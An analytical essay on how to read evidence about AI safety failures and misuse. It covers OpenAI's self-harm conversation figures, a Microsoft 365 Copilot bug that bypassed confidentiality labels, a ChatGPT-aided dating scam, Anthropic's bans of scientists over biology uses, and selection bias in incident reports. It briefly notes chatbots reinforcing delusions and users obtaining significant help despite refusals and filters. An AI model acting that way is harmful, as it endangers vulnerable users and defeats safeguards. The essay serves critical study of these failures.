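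If the first figure means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier model must have failed at least a third of those tests, because the new share can't exceed 100%. A model can evidently do very well on one set of long conversations and badly on another, and that caution also applies to the most recent result. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The article also describes independent studies that found newer ChatGPT models safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusions, so OpenAI's claim isn't the only evidence of improvement.

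OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but they can contain errors. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT respond more cautiously to someone for reasons that person can't see and may not be able to correct.

### An office assistant that read excluded mail

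An employer can label an email "confidential" and set a rule that keeps Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, a bug let Copilot Chat summarise some of these emails anyway. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox. Sent messages often quote the messages they answer, so incoming mail may also have been exposed.

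In a statement published by WFMD, a US radio station, Microsoft said it had fixed the problem, which concerned emails the user had written, and that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If nobody did, the permission check worked. But employers use labels for a different purpose. A lawyer who is allowed to read a draft settlement may still have good reason to keep it out of an AI system.

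Ordinary software failed to apply a rule, without a jailbreak by the employee or instructions hidden in an email by an attacker. Even controls that contain no language model therefore need testing. An administrator who had tested the rule with a dummy email in the inbox would have seen it work and could reasonably have concluded that all labelled mail was safe. A good test would put the same email in every folder and be run again after each update.

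The length of the exposure is less certain. TechRadar reports that the bug was first identified on 21 January 2026, while WFMD reports that the problem began that day. If TechRadar is right, the exposure probably began earlier, since bugs usually exist for some time before anyone notices them. Trade publications were reporting Microsoft's confirmation by 20 February, the date of *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026). None of these accounts gives the number of customers affected.

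### A scam built from harmless text

In February 2026, OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT accounts that ran a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service, then pressed the men who joined to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI estimated that the scam probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month, according to The News International's *From dating scams to fake lawyers*. OpenAI banned the accounts.

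An advertisement for a dating service is harmless if the service exists. A filter that read only the advertisement would have little reason to block it, and blocking all such requests would inconvenience honest dating companies. The evidence of fraud was in the connection between accounts, the demands for money and what happened on other websites. Stopping this kind of harm therefore depends on investigators, and safety benchmarks made of single prompts can't measure how well a company does it.

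OpenAI's account shows that its investigators found this operation, but not how many similar ones they missed or how much harder the scam would have been without ChatGPT. Scammers wrote persuasive advertisements long before chatbots, but a tool that quickly writes good Indonesian would presumably help a gang that doesn't speak the language.

### Scientists banned without proof of intent

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, though the same knowledge might help someone make a vaccine. The users were working scientists. Anthropic banned their accounts but said it couldn't assert that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

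Outsiders can't tell whether these bans were successes or false alarms. Anthropic didn't name the scientists, which is fair to people who may have done nothing wrong, but it also means that neither they nor their employers have publicly given their side. Because missing a real threat could be catastrophic, a company may be right to ban an account even when an innocent explanation is quite likely, so a ban doesn't prove that the company stopped a weapon.

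Anthropic says the cases are evidence of what its models can do, not of what anyone would have done with the results, which seems right. The cases also show that some users got help that Anthropic considered significant, despite the models' refusals and filters.

### How selection distorts the record

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the report containing the biology cases, covers seven kinds of harm, including surveillance and fraud. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so readers can't use the report to judge whether fraud is more common than propaganda. Every case ends with Anthropic disrupting the activity, but the report can't include misuse that Anthropic never detected, so it doesn't show what share of misuse the company catches.

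None of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's more advanced Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model without permission. These models' stronger safeguards may have kept abusers away. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and people had less time to misuse the models released partway through that period.

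News reports tend to err in the other direction, because they cover deaths that follow months of conversation but rarely cover people who call a helpline at ChatGPT's suggestion and recover. The Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to extended ChatGPT conversations, according to Digital Trends, which adds that such links don't prove the chatbot caused them. Lawsuits are selective too, because a family can sue only if it finds the chats and can get a lawyer. The conversations in these cases are probably much worse than average, but there may also be deaths that nobody has connected with a chatbot.

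Dividing the number of reported incidents by the number of users doesn't give a failure rate. If the press reported ten serious failures last year and twenty this year, the product might have become more dangerous, more people might have used it, or reporters might have started asking about chatbot use whenever they covered a death. A single well-documented incident is still good evidence of how a failure happened.

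Companies also choose which averages to publish. OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT says that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Common Sense Media published its findings on late and missing parental alerts on the same day. Both sets of findings can be accurate, because teenagers who use ChatGPT briefly, for example to get help with an essay, dominate the average. Two percent of a million teenage users would be 20,000 people, and OpenAI itself found that safeguards can weaken in long sessions.

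OpenAI also reports that when a break reminder appeared in a teenager's conversation, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes nearly half the time. Some of these users would have stopped anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI could withhold it from a randomly chosen group for a few weeks and compare how soon each group stops. If, for example, 45% stopped within five minutes with the reminder and 40% without it, the reminder would have made a difference in about one conversation in twenty.
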